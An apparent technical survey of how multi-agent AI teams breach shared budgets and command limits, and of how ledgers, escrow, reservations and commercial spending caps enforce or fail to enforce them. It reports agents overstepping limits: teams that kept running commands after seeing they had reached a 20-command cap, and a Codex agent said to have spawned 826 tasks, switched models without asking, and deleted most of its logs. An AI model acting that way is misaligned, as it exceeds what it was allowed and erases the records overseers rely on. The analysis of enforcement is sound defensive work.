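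Spree, the one program without a confirmed flaw, checked each voucher before marking it as used, just after, and again near the end of checkout. Overlapping requests could still interfere, but the affected checkouts then failed. Checking after the mark is more useful than repeating a check before acting, as Dean and Hu's defence of Unix files does, because the later check can detect another customer's mark.

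The shops' developers did not all regard these flaws as urgent. By the time of publication, they had confirmed 7 of the 18 that Warszawski and Bailis reported. Broadleaf's developers preferred to allow simultaneous voucher use, because failed checkouts would annoy customers. But a Magento user described a similar fault in ordinary business, in which a product's recorded stock fell to −14 after it went on sale.

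An agent's tool calls can easily have the same flaw as those 17 cases. If one tool looks up the balance and another makes the purchase, each call normally runs in its own transaction. Setting the database to serializable protects each transaction separately, but the balance can still change between the two calls. The purchase tool can prevent this error by checking the balance in the same transaction as the purchase.

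### Treating an agent's step as a transaction

A runtime can also draw the transaction wider, so that it covers the model's thinking. Khan tested this with agents running GPT-4o, in an experiment with three workloads:

- *Edit and review.* An editor and a reviewer both read a document, and then both write to it.
- *Plan and execute.* A planner writes a plan, and an executor reads it and writes a result.
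- *Triage.* A reporter writes a ticket, a triager reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution.

Each workload ran 100 times with no control, 100 times with locking and 100 times with snapshot isolation, for 900 sessions in all. Khan counted the sessions with a stale read, in which an agent read a value, another agent changed it, and the first agent then finished its step using the old value.

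| Control | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Khan's snapshot isolation was stricter than the usual kind for agents that had written something. When one of these agents finished a step, the runtime checked whether anyone had changed what the agent had *read*, so it would also have caught the write skew between A and B. The runtime skipped this check for agents that had written nothing.

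That exception explains all three failures in triage. In each, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version and handed off to the engineer without writing anything to the shared store, so the runtime never checked whether the ticket had changed. Khan's remedy is to also validate steps that only read.

An ordinary serializable database might not have caught these failures. Taken alone, the triager's read fits a valid serial order, in which the triager went before the reporter's second write. But the triager's conclusion reached the engineer through the conversation, and a database can't track a dependency that doesn't pass through it. The same could happen with a budget if one agent reads "$100 left" and tells another to buy.

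The experiment shows that the controls can work, but gives little evidence of how common stale reads are. Khan designed the edit-and-review workload so that both agents read the document before either wrote, which made a stale read almost certain. Both controls reached their 0% on this workload by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session. A useful system would have to run the reviewer again, and the cost would depend on how much work the reviewer had to repeat.

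In a separate test, Khan ran six scenarios modelled on published examples for agent frameworks, 100 times each. Stale reads occurred in 90 of the 100 runs where agents shared a workspace they could all change, and in none of the other 500. Every agent can also change a shared budget, so stale reads are a risk there too, though the rate will depend heavily on how the agents take turns.

Some stale reads are harmless. Khan tested whether agents from the edit-and-review sessions would have decided differently if given the current value. The reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, and the editor in none of 100, because the editor's text did not depend on what it had read. An agent checking a balance is more like the reviewer, at least when the current balance no longer covers the purchase.

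### Payments that a rollback cannot undo

So far the database has held the money. If an agent buys from an outside shop, rolling back the transaction restores the team's records, but the shop keeps the payment. Retrying can then cause an overspend even with a serializable database and a check in the right place. Suppose A and B each want to buy something for $40, and each pays the shop from inside its transaction:

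| Step | Event | Recorded as spent | Actually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B both read that $0 is spent | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | A pays $40, records it and commits | $40 | $40 |
| 3 | B pays $40 and tries to record it, but the database aborts B's transaction | $40 | $80 |
| 4 | B starts again, reads that $40 is spent, pays $40 and commits | $80 | $120 |

The two purchases together should have cost $80, which was within the budget. The database worked as specified, and the harness followed the standard advice to retry the whole transaction from the beginning. The mistake was that B paid before its transaction committed. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that programs should not treat data as valid until the transaction that read it has committed. B's commit failed, so the read on which it had based the payment was invalid.

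Outside actions can also happen in the wrong order. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, runs the tool calls from a single response concurrently. Khan gave GPT-4o mini five tools for launching a website, from creating a database to sending it live traffic, and simulated how long each would take. In 22 of 30 runs the actions finished out of order, and in some of these the traffic went live before the database existed. The agent's transcript still listed the results in the order the model had called the tools, so a developer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. Running the calls one at a time fixed the order.

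For payments, it is safer to deduct the money from the budget, commit, and only then pay the shop. If the payment fails, the team has to return the money to the budget. Reserving money before spending it is based on the same idea.

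## Which limits can be checked separately and which need a single owner

Deducting each payment from the budget before making it keeps spending within $100 only if every agent deducts from the same record. Some limits need no shared record. If a team may buy only from vendors on a fixed list, each agent can check its own copy of the list, because the other agents' purchases don't affect whether its own is allowed.

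### A test for separate checks

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give an exact test for whether agents can safely check a limit separately. The test assumes that each agent checks the limit against its own copy of the team's records, acts, and records the action in that copy. The system later merges the copies, keeping every action. Agents can safely check the limit separately if merging two copies that each satisfy it always produces a result that also satisfies it. Bailis and colleagues call this property invariant confluence.

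More exactly, let *I* be the limit and *T* the set of actions that agents may take. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be any two states that agents can reach from the same starting point by taking actions in *T* and merging copies, without breaking *I* on the way. Then *T* is invariant confluent with respect to *I* if

*I*(*D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂) is true for every such pair,

where ⊔ means merging. The $100 budget fails. Starting from nothing spent, agent A can reach a state with $60 spent, and so can agent B. Both states are valid, but the merged state has $120 spent.

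The copies in the test are conceptual and needn't be separate databases. A and B read the same balance, but neither saw the other's purchase before acting, so each counts as having its own copy.

Bailis and colleagues proved that invariant confluence is exactly what a system needs in order to guarantee four things at once:

- Every copy satisfies the limit at all times.
- The system refuses an action only if it would break the limit on the agent's own copy.
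- The copies eventually agree.
- No agent has to wait for another.

If the limit passes the test, each agent can check its own copy, and merging the copies won't break the limit. If it fails, there are two valid states that merge into an invalid one. Suppose two agents can't reach each other, and each is taking actions that lead to one of those states. Each agent's actions are valid on its own copy, so the system has to allow them. Once the agents reconnect, their copies must either merge into an invalid state or stay different forever. To avoid both outcomes, the system has to delay an agent or refuse an action that was valid on that agent's copy.

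### Testing the limits people set on agents

Whether a limit can be checked separately or needs a single owner depends on both the limit and the actions it applies to.

| Limit | What the agents may do | Can they check separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from approved vendors | Buy, with a fixed list | Yes |
| Buy only from approved vendors | Buy, and remove vendors from the list | No |
| No single purchase above $50 | Buy | Yes |
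| Total spending at most $100 | Buy | No |
| At least one administrator remains | Remove administrators | No |
| Every project name is unique | Choose any name | No |
| Every project name is unique | Choose names that start with the agent's own ID | Yes |

If the vendor list is fixed, every purchase in the merged records already satisfied the rule in the copy it came from. The same is true of the $50 limit on a single purchase, or any other condition that can be checked one record at a time. But if vendors can be removed, one agent may buy from a vendor while another removes that vendor. Bailis and colleagues describe an equivalent case, in which a company adds an employee to a department while someone else deletes the department.

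Separate checks can't enforce the administrator rule because one agent can remove Ana while another removes Ben, which is the write skew described earlier. If the agents could only add administrators, separate checks would be enough.

A small change to the actions can let agents keep names unique without coordinating. If two agents each create a project called "budget", the merged records contain the name twice. If agent A's names all start with "A-" and agent B's with "B-", no two agents can choose the same name. This works when any unique name will do, but not when the user wants the project to be called exactly "budget".

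Many ordinary business rules pass the test. Bailis and colleagues applied it to the 12 rules in TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that ten needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. However, the test covers only rules that somebody has written down, and no procedure can apply it correctly to every possible program.

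### Why a shared cap always fails

*Global Coherence* states in Proposition 3.3 that, for any budget *B* of at least 1 and any team of two or more agents, two agents' purchases can each be valid from the same starting state but together exceed *B*.

The proof needs one example for each budget *B*. If nothing has been spent and two agents each spend all of *B*, each purchase is valid alone, but the total is 2*B*. Any two purchases work if each is at most *B* and their sum is more than *B*, like the two spends of 6 from a budget of 10 mentioned earlier.

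The proof holds however clever or careful the agents are, as long as neither agent's decision depends on what the other is doing. It doesn't show how often agents will overspend. Two agents that buy a $3 item once a day may never come near the limit, but that is due to their low spending rather than their separate checks.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to money being used up. When one agent spends, less is left for the others, whereas an approved vendor stays approved however many agents buy from it. There are two standard ways to deal with this.

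### One ledger for the total

A team can keep the total in a single ledger and route every purchase through it. The ledger checks the total and records the purchase in one atomic step. If the budget is 10 and two agents each try to spend 6, the ledger accepts the first purchase and rejects the second. The agents don't need any information about the total or each other.

The ledger makes agents wait, though usually not for long. Bailis and colleagues calculated that if servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on every change to a record, they can make about 12 changes a second. That is very slow for a busy database, but few teams of agents make 12 purchases a second. A more serious drawback is that agents can't buy anything when they can't reach the ledger.

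### Dividing the budget in advance

The alternative is escrow, which divides the limit into shares that each holder can use without asking the others. If four agents share a $100 limit and each may spend up to $25, the total can't exceed $100. This replaces one limit that fails the test with four that pass, because each concerns only one agent's spending.

"Escrow" originally referred to a slightly different method, in which a single database kept the balance and set money aside for each transaction as needed (O'Neil, 1986, *The Escrow Transactional Method*). It was designed for long transactions, such as those that wait for a person, which would block everyone else if they held a lock throughout. An agent that reasons for a minute before buying causes the same problem.

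O'Neil's database keeps track of the lowest and highest values that the balance could still reach, depending on which pending transactions go through. Applied to the $100 budget, it works like this:

| Step | Event | Lowest possible balance | Highest possible balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has asked for money | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | A sets aside $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 3 | B asks for $60, and the database refuses | $40 | $100 |
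| 4 | A's purchase costs only $45 | $55 | $55 |

The database refuses B because the lowest possible balance would fall to −$20. It accepts a request only if the money is guaranteed to be available later, regardless of what the other pending transactions do or the order in which they finish. When A finishes, the database returns the unused $15. O'Neil compares this to taking an advance on travel expenses. The method is closer to a reservation than to a fixed share, since nobody divides the budget beforehand.

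Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, turned the idea into shares for databases that keep copies, called replicas, in several places. They call the result a bounded counter. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, there are 30 rights to subtract one, and three replicas might hold 10 each. A replica works out how many rights it has left as

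rights left = created here + received − given away − used

Each replica has a complete record of the rights it has used or given away, because only it can use or transfer its own rights. Its record may not yet include rights that another replica has sent. Its count of remaining rights can therefore be too low but never too high, so acting on old information can't break the limit.

This holds only if each replica handles its own operations one at a time. If two subagents draw on the same $25 share at once, they can overspend it just as A and B overspent the $100.

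### What divided shares cost

Suppose four agents hold $25 each and one of them needs a part that costs $30. It can't buy the part, although the full $100 is unspent. In general, *n* agents can hold almost *n* × *p* dollars between them and still be unable to buy anything that costs *p*, because each share may be just under *p*.

The agent can ask a colleague for $5, which leaves them with $30 and $20. But now it has to wait for a reply, and avoiding that wait was the purpose of the shares. A colleague that is offline can't help at all. (Messages that go missing during a transfer cause further trouble, which belongs with dividing budgets among subagents.)

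Balegas and colleagues reduced the waiting by moving rights in the background. A replica that runs low requests rights from a better-supplied one, equal to half the difference between their holdings. In the four-agent example, the shares are equal, so this rule would move nothing and the agent would have to request the $5 specifically.

They tested the design in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Clients in all three kept subtracting from a counter that started at 6,000 and was not supposed to go below zero. In one version, each client read the counter and then subtracted if the value was positive. That counter went below zero, and adding clients made the overshoot larger. The bounded counter never went below zero. Most of its operations were fast, but some were delayed because a replica had to fetch rights from elsewhere. These delays became more frequent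 near the end, when few rights were left. Agents that each hold a share of a budget should see the same pattern, with most delays and refusals happening as the money runs out.

Developers have since used bounded counters for money. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system's budget. *Stingray* (2025) uses bounded counters for account balances, so that a blockchain can complete payments without first agreeing on one order for all of them.

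Escrow also works for some limits that don't involve money. A team that may send ten emails an hour could give each of five agents two. If there are two administrators and one must remain, there is only one right to remove an administrator, and only one agent can hold it, so dividing the limit gives it a single owner. The same is true of a limit of one refund per order. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that merge automatically, leaves open which other rules can be enforced this way.

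### A team with 20 command runs

Study IV of *Global Coherence* tests both remedies on a team of three agents from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for studying how agents work together when none of them has full access. A Planner reads the requirements, an Executor edits files and runs commands, and a Verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. All three agents used the model gpt-6-sol. On one task, the team was allowed 20 commands in total.

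| Condition | Runs over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Harness refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Fixed shares: 14 for the Executor, 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 | 20 at most |

Showing the count helped a good deal, since the median for ordinary teams was 70, but it rarely kept the team within the limit. When the harness enforced the limit, it rejected between 1 and 32 further commands per run. Average task scores were about the same with enforcement (0.874 out of 1) as without it (0.860). Teams with fixed shares scored 0.960, but they didn't have to complete an approval step that the other enforced teams did, so the shares may not be the reason.

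An earlier attempt at the experiment failed because the harness's guard counted entries in the task's internal ledger instead of shell commands. Teams ran between 22 and 67 shell commands against the limit of 20, and the guard did not stop them.

Five runs per condition are enough to show that enforcement made a difference, but too few to estimate how often teams overspend or to rule out that enforcement makes the work somewhat worse. If enforcement had no effect, a split as extreme as 5 of 5 runs overspending without it and 0 of 5 with it would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, and 4 of 5 against 0 of 5 about 2.4% of the time. Four overruns in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

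The harness that refuses commands had no overruns in five runs, and this result depends less on statistics. If every command passes through the harness and it refuses the 21st, the team can't run more than 20, so the five runs mainly confirm that the code worked.

Study IV is weaker evidence for Proposition 3.3 than it appears, because the proposition concerns agents that each stay within the limit on their own. In TeamBench's published design, only the Executor can run commands, and Study IV gave fixed shares only to the Executor and the Verifier. If no more than two agents ran commands, then in every ordinary run at least one of them ran 29 or more, which alone exceeds the whole team's limit, and that agent would have noticed the problem by counting its own commands.

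The agents also seem to have worked mostly in turn. Kim and colleagues describe a single pass in which the agents exchange information through files. If Study IV kept that arrangement, a race probably didn't cause the overspending by teams that saw the live count. Those teams could see that they had reached the limit, and they carried on. That supports enforcing limits in code, but it is weak evidence of how often simultaneous actions break them.

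### Would better models coordinate by themselves?

These failings may be specific to current models. A more capable team of agents might track the budget without a ledger, or appoint one agent as an orchestrator to direct the others.

*Global Coherence* argues that intelligence can't replace missing information. Agents that only talk to each other can't learn anything that none of them has observed. In the paper's Study I, gpt-6-sol read a log of changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. With that event hidden and three versions possible, it got between 12 and 17 right, which is close to guessing. More reasoning, a second agent to check the answer, and a vote over five attempts did not raise the score significantly. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

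That argument is convincing for hidden facts, but agents can be shown a budget. When they can see the live count, a model that follows instructions better could stop at 20. If the agents take turns, this would be enough, and better models might well have passed the version of Study IV that displayed the count.

Simultaneous actions are harder to limit. If two agents both see a count of 19 and both run a command, the total reaches 21. To avoid this, they have to settle beforehand who gets the last command. Capable agents could do that by themselves, for instance by agreeing on shares at the start. This would be escrow, which Proposition 3.3 doesn't rule out, because the agents' checks would no longer be independent. But the limit would hold only as long as every agent remembered the agreement and kept to it.

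An orchestrator can own a budget if it is the only agent able to spend and it handles requests one at a time. A subagent that shares the root agent's tools, as in OpenAI's multi-agent feature, can buy something without asking the orchestrator. An orchestrator that learns of purchases from its subagents' summaries always works from an outdated total.

An orchestrator with sole control of the money is still a model and can approve things it should refuse. When Kim and colleagues mixed models from three companies, the Verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic test, or 22% if missing verdicts are counted as refusals. These were small models judging whole pieces of work, and any current model would do far better at comparing a total with 20. But ordinary code can make that comparison without error, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

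## What existing spending caps guarantee

In *Global Coherence*, a harness kept a team to 20 commands by counting each one before running it. The cost of a call to an AI model is harder to count in advance, because providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and nobody knows how many tokens a response will contain until it is finished. Many spending caps therefore add a call's cost to the total only after the call ends. Until then, other calls can pass a check against a total that omits that cost, just as agent B relied on a balance that omitted A's purchase.

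### Alerts, meters and admission checks

Product descriptions use words like "budget", "limit" and "cap" for three different mechanisms:

- *An alert* sends a message when spending reaches a set level. The agents carry on.
- *A meter* blocks new calls once recorded spending reaches the cap.
- *An admission check* allows a call only if its highest possible cost still fits, after allowing for the calls already under way.

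Suppose the cap is $50, recorded spending is $49.90, and an agent requests a call that could cost up to $0.40. An alert set at $40 has already gone off and has no further effect. A meter allows the call because $49.90 is below $50, so the total can reach $50.30. An admission check refuses the call because that possible total is above the cap.

Let *C* be the cap, *R* the recorded spending, *P* the most that unfinished calls could still add, and *e* the highest possible cost of the new call. A meter allows the call if

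*R* < *C*

and an admission check allows it if

*R* + *P* + *e* ≤ *C*

The admission check must also add *e* to *P* in the same atomic step, so that the next call takes it into account.

Without *P*, the check does little to limit simultaneous calls. Suppose recorded spending is $49.50 and 200 calls arrive together, each costing up to $0.40. Each call fits under the cap on its own, since it would bring the total to at most $49.90. If the check allows them all, the total can reach $129.50.

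### How far a meter can overshoot

A meter's overshoot depends on how many calls it allows before it records that spending has reached the cap. Consider the moment just before it makes that record. Recorded spending is still below *C*, and some number of calls, *K*, have started but are not yet in the total. The meter will refuse every later call, so only those *K* calls can add anything. If none of them costs more than *c*, then

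total spending < *C* + *K* × *c*

If recorded spending is just under a $50 cap while 200 calls are in flight at up to $0.40 each, those calls can add $80 and bring the total to almost $130. When an agent makes one call at a time and the meter records each call's cost before the next one starts, spending exceeds the cap by less than $0.40.

*K* is roughly the rate at which calls start multiplied by the time from starting a call to recording its cost. At 20 calls a second and ten seconds per call, *K* is about 200 if each cost is recorded as soon as the call ends. If the meter takes another 50 seconds to record each cost, *K* rises to 1,200 and the possible overshoot to $480. A slow meter can therefore allow a large overshoot even if few calls run at the same time.

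The bound also requires a maximum cost per call, *c*. Khan's *Token Budgets* mentions two provider settings that help with this, OpenAI's limit on the tokens in a completion and Anthropic's budget for a model's reasoning. These settings restrict single calls and don't track a team's total spending. Khan also warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that a limit on output tokens doesn't cover, in which case the true *c* is higher than the team expects.

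A team can enforce a firm spending limit by setting the meter's cap below that limit. If the harness allows at most 20 unrecorded calls at $0.40 each, those calls can add no more than $8, so a cap of $42 keeps the total within $50. With 200 calls, the team would have to hold back $80, more than its whole budget. The limit on unrecorded calls must also cover every agent that uses the budget, because two harnesses that each allow 20 calls can together have 40 in flight.

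### What four products promise

Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, Docker's *Budget* and Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describe four caps that teams can set on agents. Cloudflare and Redpanda each run a gateway, a service that passes requests from agents to model providers. Docker's cap is part of the program that runs the agents. Snowflake's cap covers agents that run on its data platform.

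| Product | What it caps | When it acts | When the count starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Dollars, in one shared budget or one for each agent, user or model | At the next request after recorded spending reaches the limit | When the time window resets |
| Redpanda Agentic Data Plane | Dollars for each agent | At the next request after recorded spending reaches the limit | Each day, week or month |
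| Docker's agent runtime | Dollars, tokens or working time, shared by all agents in a session | Between turns | With a new session or a restart |
| Snowflake Cortex Agents | Credits for each agent | Up to eight hours after spending exceeds the budget, or two with a faster option | Each month |

By these descriptions, none of the four is an admission check. Cloudflare is the most explicit about this. It records a request's cost after the request completes, so "a burst of concurrent requests can briefly exceed the limit". Even if enforcement catches up quickly, the team still pays for the excess.

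Docker says that a run can overshoot its cap by at most the turn already in flight, which fits the bound above for one agent. If several subagents are in the middle of a turn when spending reaches the cap, each could presumably add the cost of the rest of its turn. Docker's page also gives an example in which two agents share a three-cent budget and "together they cannot spend more than $0.03", but its sample error message further down reports $0.0312 spent of $0.0300. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the cap stops a run only after recorded spending has reached the limit. Docker advises users to leave some headroom.

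#### Shared and separate budgets

Docker's subagents share one budget. Otherwise, according to its documentation, a run could multiply its allowance by starting more subagents. Redpanda's default budget gives each agent a separate allowance, so ten agents with $50 each can spend $500, plus any overshoot.

Cloudflare can keep one budget for all requests or a separate budget for each value of a label that the application attaches to its requests, such as an agent's ID. With separate budgets, a harness that gives every new subagent a new ID also gives it a new budget, so total spending has no limit. A team can avoid this by adding a second rule that covers all requests together, because Cloudflare blocks a request if any applicable rule is over budget.

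#### Restarts and outages

Docker keeps its counters in memory, so they return to zero if the runtime restarts, even when the agent resumes a stored conversation. If a session has a $5 cap and a supervising program restarts the runtime whenever it crashes, ten crashes could allow about $55 of spending, with $5 for the original run and $5 after each restart.

Redpanda tracks spending by agent name, so deleting an agent and creating another with the same name doesn't provide a fresh budget. Deleting and recreating an agent's special budget doesn't reset its spending either, as long as a default budget exists.

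Redpanda's gateway lets requests through when it can't read the budgets or the current spending, so an outage can remove the cap. The alternative is to refuse every request until the records are available again, which would stop all the agents. A team that cannot afford an overrun should prefer refusal, but a team that runs a customer service desk might prefer to let requests through.

#### Spending that never reaches the total

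A cap also depends on complete records. Docker can't price an unknown model, so calls to it add nothing to the dollar total unless the user supplies a price. Docker's budget also doesn't apply to agents that run on an external harness. Cloudflare estimates costs from token counts and published prices, and refers users to the provider's dashboard for the exact bill. Redpanda leaves out the cost of its safety checks and records a call as $0 if the user's subscription covers it.

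Snowflake assigns a request to the product where it began. If a user starts in Snowflake CoWork, which then calls an agent, a budget that covers only the agent doesn't count the cost. Better timing wouldn't fix these omissions, because the spending never enters the total.

### Caps that act hours later

Snowflake's budget works more like an alert than a cap until the customer adds a procedure that revokes access. Snowflake checks spending periodically and runs the procedure when it finds spending has crossed a threshold. Revoking one role doesn't stop a user who also has access through another, so Snowflake tells customers to check for this. It also suggests an alert at 80% of the budget, which gives people time to respond if spending rises slowly.

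Amazon's cloud service, AWS, appears to have a similar delay. Its budget actions can restrict an account when spending crosses a threshold, but a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) warned that they run only after AWS refreshes its budget figures. In the meantime, a thief with a stolen key could run up a $14,000 bill for Claude models. AWS's activity log records a call within minutes, but the call's cost takes about a day to appear in the billing data. A team can therefore react sooner by watching the calls and estimating their cost.

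Khan recommends AWS budget actions for teams that use only AWS, because a provider can enforce a limit that the customer's own code can't bypass. This is an advantage over a check in the harness, but the limit may still take effect after the money has been spent.

Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that a customer was billed about $18,400 despite a budget of about $7 and a $1,400 spending cap. No agent was at fault; an attacker found the customer's exposed key and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight.

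A simple burst of simultaneous calls probably doesn't explain an overshoot that large. The average request cost about 31 cents, so if costs were fairly even, the attacker reached $1,400 after about 4,600 requests, and more than 55,000 others got through after that. Slow recording of spending could explain this, or the cap may not have applied to those requests.

### Budgets for a whole Codex session

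Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recently gained a budget that covers all the agents in a session. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the earlier controls as a monthly spending cap in OpenAI's dashboard, a display of token prices and the user's discipline in choosing cheaper models. A monthly cap can protect an account, but it does little to help someone who wants to limit one job to $20.

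The new feature reached test versions in August. According to *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), it keeps one token count for the root agent and its subagents, reminds them of the budget as they work, and aborts turns when the budget runs out. Aborting a turn should reduce the overshoot compared with waiting for it to end, since one turn may contain many calls, but it can't recover the cost of tokens already produced.

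Codex users had reason to want a shared budget. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a public bug report that recorded 632 concurrent entries into the agent's session loop within one second. The user's weekly allowance ran out 20 to 50 times faster than with a single agent. If 632 calls were running at once and each could cost $0.40, spending could overshoot a metered cap by about $250.

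### A catalogue of budget overruns

Races are one of several reasons that agents overspend. The catalogue in Khan's *Token Budgets* has 110 entries from 2023 to 2026, of which 63 are confirmed overruns. The other 47 are supporting entries, made up of 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

Khan chose established open-source projects that either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs, then searched their public issue reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". The search found 167 candidates, and 110 of them described a loss, a specific cause or a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

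A second person then classified the entries without seeing Khan's decisions. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.84 for four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. That is strong agreement, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63, which comes from a separate grouping that nobody can reproduce by filtering on the labels. Under the four labels, 82 of the 110 entries are bugs.

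Agreement on causes was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44. Khan counted the causes across all 110 entries, including feature requests and other supporting cases:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget mechanism | 12 |
| Parallel delegation | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 |
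| Images and other media | 6 |

Parallel delegation, the category that contains the races, accounts for 10% of the entries, which is clearly a minority even allowing for the raters' disagreements. Retry loops, which can happen with a single agent, appear more than twice as often.

A working cap would limit the cost of most of these failures, whatever their cause. But fixing race conditions in existing caps would not help projects that have no cap. Races may also cause a larger share of failures as more projects add budgets, because these races can occur only where there is a limit to exceed.

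The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed projects, but not how often they happen, because Khan did not count the agent runs that stayed within budget. The search also left out closed products and reports that companies kept private. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then.

Khan also examined 20 other popular projects chosen without budget keywords and found candidate cases in 12, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of the original search. However, only one person classified those cases, and the count doesn't show how often agents fail, because a project with one overrun in a million runs would count the same as a project with one in ten.

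Khan also found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid for one. This isn't surprising, because the cases come from issue reports, and people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

### Two large bills in 2026

The largest loss by one user in Khan's catalogue was about $2,150. Two cases that became public in September 2026 were far more expensive.

One case, from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security business, involved a financial company that used an agent to look for errors in its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made over 15,000 calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers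 the report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case in detail.

Churchill's own reading is that the agent had no cap that could stop it. One agent in a loop is enough to explain the bill, and nothing in the account suggests that several agents exceeded a working cap by spending at the same time.

The calls probably overlapped. More than four started every second, at an average of about $3.33 each, and a model call that expensive is unlikely to finish in a quarter of a second. If each took ten seconds, about 42 were running at a time, and an ordinary meter with a $500 cap might have overshot by about $140. That is a serious error for a $500 budget, but the cap would still have prevented almost all of the loss. A cap that acted two hours late would have taken effect only after the incident was over.

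Churchill recommends checking a total before each paid action and refusing any call that would push the total over the limit. When calls overlap, as they do here, the check would also have to count calls still in progress.

The evidence for the other case, which involves Codex, is weaker. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10 a user asked Codex to check a product's interface. The agent reportedly started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens. It also deleted most of its logs, which makes the account hard to verify.

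According to Cross, the user had no spending cap or alert. If so, this case also involved a missing cap, despite the large number of parallel tasks. The user's version of Codex was older than the test versions that introduced the shared session budget.

A single meter for the whole session would have limited spending much better than a separate cap on each task. The 826 tasks cost about $94 each on average, and a $100 cap on each could have permitted up to $82,600 in total. The session meter would have overshot its limit by about $330, even if every task had made one unrecorded $0.40 call.

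## Reserving money before it is spent

Hotels often place a hold on a guest's card at check-in, for example $300. The bank sets that amount aside, the hotel charges the actual bill at checkout, and the bank frees the rest. Agents can share a budget in a similar way. Before each call, the harness reserves the most that the call could cost. Afterwards, it settles the reservation, replacing it with the actual cost and releasing the remainder.

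A card hold gives a weaker guarantee than a spending cap needs. A restaurant in the United States can add a tip after the bank has approved the bill, so the final charge may exceed the hold. To enforce a spending cap, a system must ensure that no call costs more than the amount reserved for it.

### The algorithm

A ledger can apply the admission check described earlier by keeping two totals, recorded spending *R* and open reservations *P*. As before, *C* is the cap and *e* is the most the new call can cost.

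1. *Reserve.* In one atomic step, the ledger checks that *R* + *P* + *e* ≤ *C* and, if so, adds *e* to *P*. Otherwise it refuses, and the harness doesn't make the call.
2. *Call.* The harness makes the call.
3. *Settle.* In one atomic step, the ledger subtracts *e* from *P* and adds the actual cost, *a*, to *R*.

If the harness knows that the call never started, the ledger subtracts *e* from *P* and adds nothing to *R*. Here are three agents with a $100 cap, each asking for a call that could cost $40:

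| Step | Event | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first agent reserves $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 2 | The second agent reserves $40 | $0 | $80 |
| 3 | The third agent asks for $40, and the ledger refuses | $0 | $80 |
| 4 | The first agent's call ends and costs $15 | $15 | $40 |
| 5 | The third agent asks again and reserves $40 | $15 | $80 |

The refusal in step 3 was temporary, because other calls might cost less than their reservations. If *R* + *e* alone is more than *C*, waiting can't help, since *R* never falls. A harness can use this to decide whether to queue a call or give up on it.

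If the ledger is a row in a database, one conditional update can make the reservation:

`UPDATE budget SET reserved = reserved + 40 WHERE id = 1 AND spent + reserved + 40 <= 100`

The harness has to commit this update, and confirm that it changed a row, before it makes the call.

Settlement must be atomic too. If the ledger released the first agent's $40 and recorded the $15 a moment later, another agent could reserve money in between against a total that omitted the $15. The ledger must also settle each reservation only once, because a second settlement would release money reserved for another agent's call.

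A small change to the admission rule can let spending exceed the limit. The *budget* package of ionagent, an open-source agent project, reserves and settles in atomic steps. According to the documentation for version 0.1.2, it admits a call as long as spending plus existing reservations is below the limit. This rule doesn't count the new call's own *e*, so with $99 of a $100 limit already committed, it would admit a $10 call, and spending could reach $109. Contrary to the documentation, spending can therefore exceed the limit by almost one reservation even if the estimates are true upper bounds. This is still far better than a meter, which can overshoot by the cost of every call in flight.

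### Why the cap holds

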